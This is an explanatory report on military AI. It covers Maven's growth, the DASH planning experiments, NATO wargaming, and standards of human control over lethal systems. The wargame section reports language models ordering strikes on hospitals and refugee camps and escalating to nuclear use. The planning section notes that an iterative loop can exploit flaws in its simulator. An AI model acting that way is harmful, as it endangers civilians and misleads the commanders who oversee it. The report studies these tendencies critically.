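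The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for planning strikes across a theatre. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that one budget line, Mission Command Applications, would grow from about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026 to more than $2 billion in 2027. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 amount would pay for wider access to Maven. The Pentagon plans to request at least $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, for a five-year total of more than $9.6 billion.

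The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The system's uses now extend beyond targeting, including to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

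### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven is the claim in Probasco's 2024 study that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the much larger targeting cell of 2003. She gives no source and doesn't say whether the two cells matched on targets per day, minutes from detection to firing, or hits. Speed or volume is a reasonable guess, because the general who championed the project judged progress by the efficiency of targeting.

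The evidence came largely from the unit that had developed the system. Probasco and her colleagues worked under an agreement with the Corps, which shared data from Maven and let them watch training. They interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. She asked how the Army had managed to build such software and deliberately left out operational details. The study is detailed and convincing on that question, but it did not test the software's performance.

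The head counts may not be comparable either. Probasco writes that the Corps had roughly 20 people "in its targeting cell", while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". The first figure covers the people in the room, but the second seems to include people who supported them from elsewhere. Maven's users also have outside support, including from the analysts who run the satellites, the companies that train the models and the engineers who sat beside the soldiers during exercises. If 180 such people supported the 20, the ratio would fall from 100 to 1 to about 10 to 1, which would still be a large gain.

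How well an exercise substitutes for war depends on its design. The Scarlet Dragon series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the Corps' headquarters and now takes place three times a year. Participants practise the full sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, setting priorities, assigning the rest to firing units and shooting. They start with simple simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles timed to these events, so each exercise also tested the latest version.

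Scarlet Dragon is therefore good evidence that the parts work together. It is weaker evidence about war, where an enemy hides, jams radios and builds decoys, and where civilians don't follow a script. In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers know what each target really is. They could count every wrong identification and missed target and publish the error rates next to the speed, but the 20-to-2,000 comparison doesn't include such a count.

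Officials told GAO that a Corps targeting team processed 55 targets a day in support of one contingency operation, and that they believed more advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. Army leaders want to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, each to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people worked separately to meet that goal, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Central Command told GAO that data-sharing tools from another series of experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. In the 2026 Iran campaign, Stanley said, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures show that the software can support work at scale, but they measure only output and include any wrong targets along with the right ones.

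### Delta and CJADC2

Ukraine built its battlefield software from the bottom up. Delta began in 2016, when volunteers drew a digital map to help soldiers in the Donbas region see what was in front of them. According to CSIS, developers then responded to wartime needs by adding applications one at a time for keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, streaming live video with AI analysis, and sending secure messages. Delta takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that detect aircraft, allied intelligence, and civilians who report sightings through a chatbot. Its developers connected it to NATO data standards and a Polish artillery system only after it worked.

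Russian military theorists cite Delta as a Ukrainian advantage, and Russia is hurrying to build an equivalent called Svod. Russian drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that civilians developed to meet demand from the front. Russia has effectively shelved its twenty-year-old counterpart to CJADC2 in favour of such tools.

CJADC2 started with the Pentagon's 2019 goal of connecting "every sensor to every shooter". A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regard that goal as unrealistic and unhelpful. Over the next five years, Pentagon briefings described CJADC2 as a warfighting function, an ability, a capability, and the art and science of decision-making. They also said that it was not a program and had no single end state. Such loose descriptions make it hard for a headquarters to know whether a purchase counts towards the goal. In October 2024 the team in charge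 listed 12 functions that systems should perform, such as tracking targets continuously and generating courses of action.

CSIS blames much of the US difficulty on starting projects from the top, but Maven developed much as Ukraine's Delta did, with one corps trying out software and developers fixing it every few months. Probasco also found that this work depended on senior leaders protecting and funding it. The lesson may be that users need to shape the software early, whoever has the original idea.

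Delta also had an easier technical start. Its developers could design around new sensors and add older equipment later, while the Pentagon has to connect bombers, ships and missile batteries that it bought over several decades. Delta serves one country fighting one main war on its own soil, whereas the US military has 11 combatant commands around the world. CSIS makes a good case for the way Ukraine built Delta but gives no figures for Delta's speed or errors to compare with the claims about Maven.

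### Many programmes, one aim

In April 2025, GAO mainly criticized the Pentagon for having no framework for deciding which command-and-control investments served CJADC2, or for measuring progress. Officials at several combatant commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed. Units that ran successful experiments didn't share the lessons widely, so others risked solving the same problems again. Overclassification slowed the movement of data, and the team in charge of CJADC2 had no power to change the rules. Officials also worried about depending on a single software supplier. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework, share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two recommendations and partly with the first, arguing that its process for managing related investments together would largely meet that need once it matured.

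The overlap is easy to see in a list of some of the main efforts, drawn from GAO and CSIS:

| Organisation | Effort | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Next Generation Command and Control | Integrates the Army's own command systems |
| Navy | Project Overmatch | Connects ships and other forces spread over long distances |
| Air Force and Space Force | Battle Network, including the Advanced Battle Management System | Links sensors, weapons and logistics across both services |
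| Marine Corps | Project Dynamis | Provides the Corps' service-wide Maven licence |
| Indo-Pacific Command | Joint Fires Network | Gives planners a shared picture of targets and tools for planning strikes |

The Air Force's network joins roughly 50 programmes, according to Blumenstein in *DAF BATTLE NETWORK ‘as lethal as ever,’ says C3BM leader*. Some of these programmes are large. The trade publication ExecutiveBiz puts the fiscal 2027 request for the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System at $1.04 billion.

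The Army launched Next Generation Command and Control in July 2025, even though it has a Maven contract. It gave prototype contracts to Lockheed Martin and Anduril, each with its own team of suppliers. Munoz, in *Pentagon budget 2027*, reports a $3.7 billion request for this programme and a related replacement of older network equipment. The money would equip two divisions in fiscal 2027, according to Executive Gov. CSIS thinks the Army is repeating the CJADC2 pattern within a single service, starting with another grand design and working down towards the soldier.

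Pentagon officials partly accept the criticism. In their budget papers, they promise to move from "fragmented deployments" to shared tools. In his memo, Feinberg also called for a plan to speed up CJADC2, including a study of whether one manager should oversee the whole effort and whether Maven should move into that manager's office.

### An intelligence picture or an operational picture

Another problem with making Maven the centre of CJADC2, CSIS argues in its paper on autonomy, is that the software was built to provide a common intelligence picture, which mainly shows sensor information about the enemy. A common operational picture also covers friendly forces and civilians, and a commander has to be able to direct forces from it. CSIS wants it to support mission planning, keep aircraft apart and coordinate thousands of drones in real time.

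Tracking moving objects is harder than mapping fixed ones because delay makes their positions wrong. If an ammunition depot appears on the map a minute late, it is still in the same place. A friendly drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves about 1.7 kilometres in that minute, and a helicopter pilot who relies on its displayed position may fly into it. An outdated position can look the same on the screen as a current one.

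Other accounts describe Maven as more capable. Probasco wrote in 2024 that it showed the positions of friendly forces and could give allies a common operating picture, and CSIS's own guide to the system describes it showing friendly forces and civilian populations on the same screen. These accounts are compatible if Maven can display friendly forces but can't yet manage all their movements in real time. In an interview with DefenseScoop, a former senior defence official made a similar distinction between a platform that gives people information and one they use to command. The official said it would be "a big deal" if staff began targeting directly from Maven instead of using it to generate targets for people to review.

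### The case for the US approach

The strongest point in favour of Maven is that people use it. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Planning has benefited as well as targeting. Central Command's planners used to get information separately from operations and logistics staff, then combine it in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible. After the Pentagon's digital office joined two large data systems, the planners could see supply problems at once and adjust the plan.

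Some duplication is also reasonable. A submarine needs to stay quiet and may be out of contact for long periods, while an infantry division sends a constant stream of reports, so one design is unlikely to suit both. GAO itself accepts that services and commands need to buy systems for their own missions. Competition also helped Maven, whose managers sometimes gave several companies the same task during development and compared the results. But the separate programmes do need a way to exchange data. The criticism is strongest on this point, because when systems can't share a target, analysts have to copy it from one to another by hand.

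Making Maven a program of record should help with training and testing, which fast-growing experiments tend to neglect. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services needed a signal to take this work seriously. She also thinks that Maven succeeded because it had "very little structure", and that it would have grown more slowly as a program of record from the start. She wonders whether the structure the Pentagon is now adding will squash the innovation.

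More money won't remove every limit on these systems. Maven runs in the cloud, and the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data. In Harper's account, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. At the front, the problem is poor connections. The fiscal 2027 request includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with poor links. Army units also told CSIS that they were still struggling with badly fitting versions of the map software on their Android devices.

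## AI that drafts operational plans and runs wargames

Writing a plan is harder to automate than ranking launchers for one strike. A plan covers many units over days or weeks, it depends on what the enemy does, and there is no correct answer to check it against afterwards. Staffs break planning into steps, which differ slightly between armies.

Planning starts with mission analysis, in which officers establish what the higher commander wants, what forces they have and what limits they must respect. They then develop several courses of action, which must be feasible and differ in substance so that the commander has a real choice. Next, the staff wargames them. Some officers play the enemy, and the group talks through each move, the likely reaction and the reply. They may find, for example, that two battalions need the same road on the same night. The staff then compares the options by criteria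 such as risk, speed and expected losses. The commander decides, and the staff writes the orders.

A language model can read the guidance and write drafts at almost every step of planning. Language models have needed help from simulators, which calculate what happens when units move and fight, and from optimisers, which divide trucks, aircraft and ammunition among tasks. After experiments with army staff officers from US Northern Command, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, concluded that the models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or retain material beyond their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

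The Pentagon's Thunderforge prototype combines planning and wargaming. A team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril won the contract in March 2025. Drinkall describes a system that would use language models to draft plans and orders, then wargame the courses of action automatically, starting with the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

### One loop, from prompt to revised plan

In an invented example, a brigade has to keep a bridge open until noon on Friday. An officer gives a language model the aim, the forces available (two battalions, 40 supply trucks and fuel for two days) and the constraint that no artillery shell may land within 300 metres of a village. The officer asks for courses of action in a fixed format, with a unit, a place and a time on every line, so that other programs can read them.

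One draft puts both battalions on the far bank. The optimiser schedules the trucks and confirms there are enough. The simulator runs the plan 200 times, varying the weather, the breakdowns and the enemy's moves at random, and the bridge stays open in 122 runs, or 61%. In most failures the battalions run out of fuel on Thursday, because the fuel trucks have to cross the bridge under fire. The officer sends this result back to the model, which revises the plan to move the fuel across on the first night and keep one company on the near bank. The new version succeeds in 156 runs, or 78%.

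With 200 runs, chance alone can shift a score of 61% by about seven points either way. The 17-point gain is therefore probably real inside the simulator, but a rise to 64% could easily have been chance. Both scores measure success in the simulator, not the probability that the actual bridge will stay open. If the simulated enemy can never attack a fuel dump at night, the revised plan may have scored higher because of that omission. Further rounds can make this worse, since the loop keeps whatever raises the score, including plans that exploit the simulator's mistakes. The officer has to find out why a revision scored better before trusting it.

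### Speed and quality in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published figures comparing software with people at parts of this work. They come from three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the service said AI made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without adding mistakes.

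DASH 2 tested one function, matching an identified target with the best available weapon. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to write their software. Henley reports in an official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. She writes that the software was about as accurate as people.

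Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, gave reporters a less flattering account. People had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, or 400 times as many per minute. But not all of the software's plans were viable. Its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. His account is consistent with Henley's if the human plans also contained errors. Henley also mentions that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is good news for the developers, but it also means that one flaw was spoiling at least a fifth of the output.

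Flaws of this kind limit the value of having many options. Suppose each plan has a 70% chance of being sound. If the errors were independent, all ten plans in a set would fail only about six times in a million. But if the program ignores fog, all ten may fail on the same foggy morning. Sorting the plans also takes time. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, so an officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for each problem. Beyond the first few, more options help only if something other than the program that wrote them can reject the bad ones.

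DASH 3, in September 2025, moved on to full courses of action. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97%. The release also calls the software "up to 90% faster", but a 90% cut from 19 minutes would leave nearly two minutes, so these figures can't all describe the same measurement.

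The 97% is the best tool's score, whereas the 48% describes typical human work. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their training and put them under stress. One operator had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The winning company had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts for its software beforehand.

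Weather was missing too, except where organisers announced its effects by hand, such as a closed airfield. The 97% is therefore weak evidence about the kind of mistake Claude had described after DASH 2. Still, a tool that stores every missile's range would be useful in any headquarters, because tired officers forget many of them. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave her team a foundation to build on.

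Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and got each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, about 67% of plans would be error-free.

In May 2026 the Air Force began combining the steps in an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "multi"). The software recommended possible actions against a target, ranked the means of carrying them out and built courses of action around the best matches. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia says that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it completed five or six. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air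 Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way, and he did not say what share of the plans were workable. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which covers a later DASH experiment in 2026, does not give that figure either. By then Ohlund's team was setting ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to war but much harder to score.

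### When a staff asks the machine first

The DASH figures mostly compare software with people, whereas Wilcox and Metcalf studied people planning with software in two US Army exercises in July 2025. Both exercises used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In an exercise on the Pacific, the instructors discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution. The plan it produced looked valid but didn't account for limited resources. The team noticed the flaw about 30 minutes into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted so late that it nearly lost the game. Wilcox and Metcalf see this as an example of both automation bias and anchoring, in which a first suggestion keeps later thinking close to it.

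In the other exercise, student strategists had to propose a US policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, but neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that command decisions require reasoning about unprecedented situations, which models that learn from past patterns can't do.

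The anchoring episode is the more useful of the two because it shows a specific way a staff can go wrong and supports Wilcox and Metcalf's advice that officers should think a problem through before consulting a model. The Taiwan episode doesn't support the larger claim. The students missed Taiwan as well, the scenario never mentioned it, and Taiwan is not an unprecedented subject. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so later models may not fail in the same way. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. Neither exercise had a comparison group, so they can't show whether teams with Donovan did worse overall than teams without it. Their deeper worry is that officers who rely on such tools will lose the judgement command depends on, and testing that would take years.

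### Language models in simulated conflicts

A feasible plan can still be unlawful or reckless. Researchers look for tendencies towards such plans by putting AI models in charge of imaginary countries and recording the models' choices.

Drinkall's benchmark ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented countries, and each country chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. Five of the 30 available actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Such strikes break the legal principle of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives. LLaMA-3.1 ordered at least one in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation was 3.47 for LLaMA-3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and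 0.90 for Gemini-2.5, though only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant.

Even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up less than 2% of the maximum of 252 actions per simulation (6 × 14 × 3). Choosing actions at random would have produced about 42 such strikes. The models were clearly avoiding these targets, but not reliably enough for a staff that must never propose striking a hospital.

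Drinkall also scored strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, such as railway stations and power plants, by expected civilian casualties. Each score is an average from three historical attacks on similar targets, and the scores range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The mean score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have understated the harm. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and no human players faced the same choices.

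In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

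Claude escalated to tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices. No model picked any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and lost all of those games against the other models, but with a deadline it reached nuclear use every time and won 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the wild play may simply be a model following that description.

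Two studies from August 2026 tested somewhat newer models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine of them to advise a country called Alpha on the last move of a board game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them always wins. In one version Alpha is about to win anyway, so the strike is pointless. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Sonnet's rate rose to 93% when the prompt included an instruction to do all its reasoning in English, which a staff officer might add without expecting it to matter. When the prompt was in Japanese, Sonnet never launched.

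The other study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, tested how models advise real countries. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and ran every version five times on each of eight models. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. On average, the models recommended nuclear use or threats three times as often when advising North Korea (31%) as when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines.

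GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | GPT-5.2's role | How often it reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader of a nuclear power over many turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Adviser in a board game that a launch always wins | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing among five options in a written crisis | Under 2% of answers |

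Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and another counts single answers. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about a third of 20-turn games. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the settings. Payne's players lead countries that can lose everything, Touchent's prompt tells the player to win and doesn't mention civilians, and Jensen and colleagues offer a plain list of options with no score to maximise.

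None of these percentages can be used to predict how often a model would give a real commander the same advice. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. The list of options also affects what models recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

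Wargames can show that a model is capable of a dangerous choice, and researchers can use them to compare models under identical conditions. They can also show that a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, which may be the most practical finding for a headquarters. In the CSIS and Scale AI study, all five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Staff who ask a question only once would not see this variation.

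Comparison with human players would make the results much easier to interpret. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. None of the four tests here includes such a comparison, and newer models have since outperformed the ones they used. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers and testing complete systems, with the prompts, documents and tools that users will have. Scale AI makes Donovan and works on Thunderforge, so it could test its own products that way.

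### Exercises and wargames in NATO

NATO is trying similar tools in training exercises, where mistakes do little harm. Its Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, runs the alliance's largest and most complex exercises. Experienced planners write the storylines and the events, such as a cyberattack on a port, that force participants to make decisions. In January 2026 the centre took charge of bringing AI into this work, according to *Joint Warfare Centre Advances AI in NATO Training and Exercises* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026).

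NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) describes two tools inside NATO's version of Maven. One drafts a storyline and a first set of events, which planners edit and reuse. The other proposes enemy moves in response to allied moves, so the officers playing the enemy can keep up. During the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026, a small team also gave an AI agent the reference documents and had it suggest events for the unscripted phase.

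An editor can deal with a weak suggestion in an exercise in a few minutes, but a simulated enemy that is too easy to predict is a larger risk. If staffs also draft their plans with the model that suggests the enemy's moves, the plan and the simulated enemy may share the same blind spots, and the plan will look better than it is. Officers who know the real opponent can correct for this if they feel free to reject the model's suggestions.

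In May 2026 the training centres were still working out how to measure the benefits. Possible measures included the time needed to write a script, the number of versions planners can produce, the delay before the enemy responds and the workload of exercise staff. These measure speed and volume, like the measures in the DASH releases. Experts will separately judge whether the events and enemy moves are credible, which will be a better indication of the quality of the training.

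NATO also uses AI in wargames that test ideas rather than train a headquarters. The Joint Warfare Centre held its first, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025 to find out whether teams of people and AI are viable in wargaming (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *From Strategy to Code*, 2025). NATO's mountain warfare centre tested AI-assisted tactical decisions in a game about mountain combat (NATO Mountain Warfare Centre of Excellence, *Multidomain Operations Wargame Supported by Generative AI*). In June 2026, a team of more than 105 people from 21 nations met at Oxford Brookes University in England. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that they used a commercial platform to turn months of research into two playable wargames in less than a week, and that they wanted to expose hidden assumptions about NATO's capabilities, which also matter for long-range force planning.

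Oxford Brookes hosted another AI wargaming experiment in November 2026, under Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Task Force Maven. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* calls it the first of its kind for the alliance, but the Stavanger game took place a year earlier, so this can be true only in some narrow sense. The article names no models and reports no results. David told Forces News that senior commanders already support the new tools, but that his own peers resist them and would rather stick with PowerPoint. A published comparison of plans made with and without the software would give those peers a better basis for deciding whether to switch.

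## What human control of a military decision means

Nobody can undo a strike, whereas staff can discard a bad draft before anyone acts on it. When software helps choose what a force attacks, someone has to define how much a person must do for the decision to count as human. Officials, lawyers and researchers mostly use four standards, and a group of researchers in Australia argued for an additional one in 2026. The standards measure different things, so a system can meet one and fail another.

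### Five ways to describe the person's part

A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can stop it. Both phrases describe a person's role in a process, but not how much that person understands. An officer is in the loop whether they approve forty strikes in a minute or study each one for half an hour.

US policy on autonomous weapons, set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. As Noah Tan explains in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's surroundings. A torpedo in empty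 ocean and a drone over a market town would call for different levels of judgement.

The idea of meaningful human control grew out of a fear that autonomous weapons might operate over a wide area for long periods without human supervision. It has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes four common elements from earlier reviews. First, operators need training and clear information about the weapon and the situation. Second, they need a way to change the weapon's settings, switch it off or stop it attacking a particular target, and enough time to understand what they see before they intervene. Third, developers must test the system until it behaves predictably. Fourth, a chain of accountability must run from the first design until the system leaves service.

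Hepworth and colleagues would replace this standard with meaningful human command, which extends mission command to machines. The commander gives the machine an aim, limits and a list of events to report, and the machine works out how to achieve the aim. It may act only within the range of behaviour for which it has been tested and certified.

| Standard | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | What the person needs time for |
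|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | What the system proposes | Approve or refuse each action | A yes or no before each action |
| Human on the loop | What the system is doing now | Stop it | Noticing a fault and stopping the system before serious harm |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | How the system works and where it fails | Decide whether, where and when to use it, and switch it on and off | Varies with the situation, and may all come before activation |
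| Meaningful human control | The system, the situation and the likely effect | Change its settings, switch it off or spare one target | Understanding new information and then acting on it |
| Meaningful human command | What the machine's certification covers | Set the aim, the limits and the events to report | Setting limits beforehand and answering requests afterwards |

The case for the newer standard rests on how armies fight. An enemy can jam a radio link, so a system that needs constant supervision is vulnerable. Waiting for a person also loses the speed that made automation attractive. And armed forces already assign responsibility through command, since a general answers for a battalion without directing its every move. The jamming argument is the strongest, but it counts against only one of the four elements of meaningful human control, the ability to intervene. The other three, training,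 testing and accountability, don't depend on a radio link. Hepworth and colleagues also object that meaningful human control assumes micro-management, although their own definition doesn't require a person to steer the system remotely.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if a human "on the loop" can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank doesn't. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and rank targets for the operator, choose when to fire and home in on the selected target.

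Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The reviewers check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, that the tests include an enemy's countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon needs another review if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

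Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. The second is supervised weapons that protect a crewed ship or an occupied base from sudden or massed attack, and the third is supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Both kinds of supervised weapon may select only equipment as targets. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by disabling an engine with microwaves. All four kinds still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not cover cyber tools, mines or unarmed platforms.

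These rules do not require a human in the loop. The directive asks for human judgement, which people can exercise when they design a weapon, approve it, choose where and when to use it, and switch it on. It also includes a procedure for approving weapons that fire without a person approving each shot, which would be unnecessary if the Pentagon wanted a person to approve every one. Tan thinks the natural reading is that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon. He may well be right, but the directive explains how to get approval without listing which weapons have it, and the Pentagon hasn't directly said whether any do.

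In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear what has changed or whether the Pentagon has finished the update. The January 2023 text is still the version to use. Congress may also set rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in July, which does not by itself make the rules law.

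### A ship under missile attack

Suppose a missile comes over the horizon 20 kilometres from a warship at 700 metres a second. It will hit in about 29 seconds. If the radar takes 5 seconds to confirm the track, and the ship must fire at least 12 seconds before impact, the crew has about 12 seconds to decide. If four missiles arrived at once, the crew would have about 3 seconds for each.

A human in the loop could hardly check anything in 3 seconds. A human on the loop has the narrow but real job of stopping the system if they learn something the radar can't detect, for example that the blip is the ship's own helicopter returning. The directive allows this arrangement without senior review. It requires only that the supervisor can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which implies that some damage is acceptable. More time would not guarantee a better decision. The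 captain of the Vincennes was in the loop and had minutes rather than seconds when his ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

The captain exercises most of the useful judgement before the attack, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, which directions it covers and how fast an object must fly before the system treats it as a missile. A threshold of 500 metres a second would spare an airliner flying at 250, but it would also let a slow cruise missile through. The ship can meet the standard of meaningful human control if these earlier choices count, but not if the standard applies to each shot, because there is too little time.

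Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, warn that passive monitoring is not enough when a person only supervises a system. They want fixed points at which the supervisor must intervene or review what the system has done. On a ship, those points would have to fall between attacks. Meaningful human command applies easily to this case, because the captain's settings are already the kind of limits it requires.

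### An officer with a ranked list

Suppose software ranks ten possible targets on an officer's screen. Nothing happens until the officer approves one, so a human is literally in the loop. Under the directive, this arrangement would be semi-autonomous at most, because a person still selects the target, and it would not need senior review. It may still be further from meaningful human control than the ship is.

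To choose well, the officer needs to know how old the images are, what evidence put a target at the top and what the software left off the list. The officer must also be able to reject all ten targets, ask for more images or look at the sensor data directly. These checks take time, and the US Army's goal of fifty decisions an hour would leave only 72 seconds for each. Someone who needs ten minutes to check a target can do only six in an hour. An officer working at either pace counts as in the loop, so the term offers little reassurance about decision support.

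Annett and Giordano argue that software can influence a decision before the officer starts to think about it, because ranking the options also frames the choice. They write that early decision-support tools for surveillance have already narrowed what people considered, but they give no figures. They recommend that operators question the model's assumptions as well as its answers, which is sensible if there are ten minutes to decide but of little use if there are only 72 seconds.

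The concept of meaningful human command adds less when the commander hasn't delegated the choice of target, but it does draw attention to whoever wrote the rule that ranks the targets. An officer who approves the top target on the list also accepts whatever the rule left out, such as a nearby farmhouse, often without knowing about it.

### A drone that loses its link

In the orchard example, suppose the pilot marks the launch truck on the screen, and jamming then cuts the link 90 seconds before the drone arrives. If the truck is still there, the drone homes in on it much as a fire-and-forget missile would. The directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous because a person in the loop chose the target. But once the link is cut, nobody can stop the drone, so nobody is on the loop.

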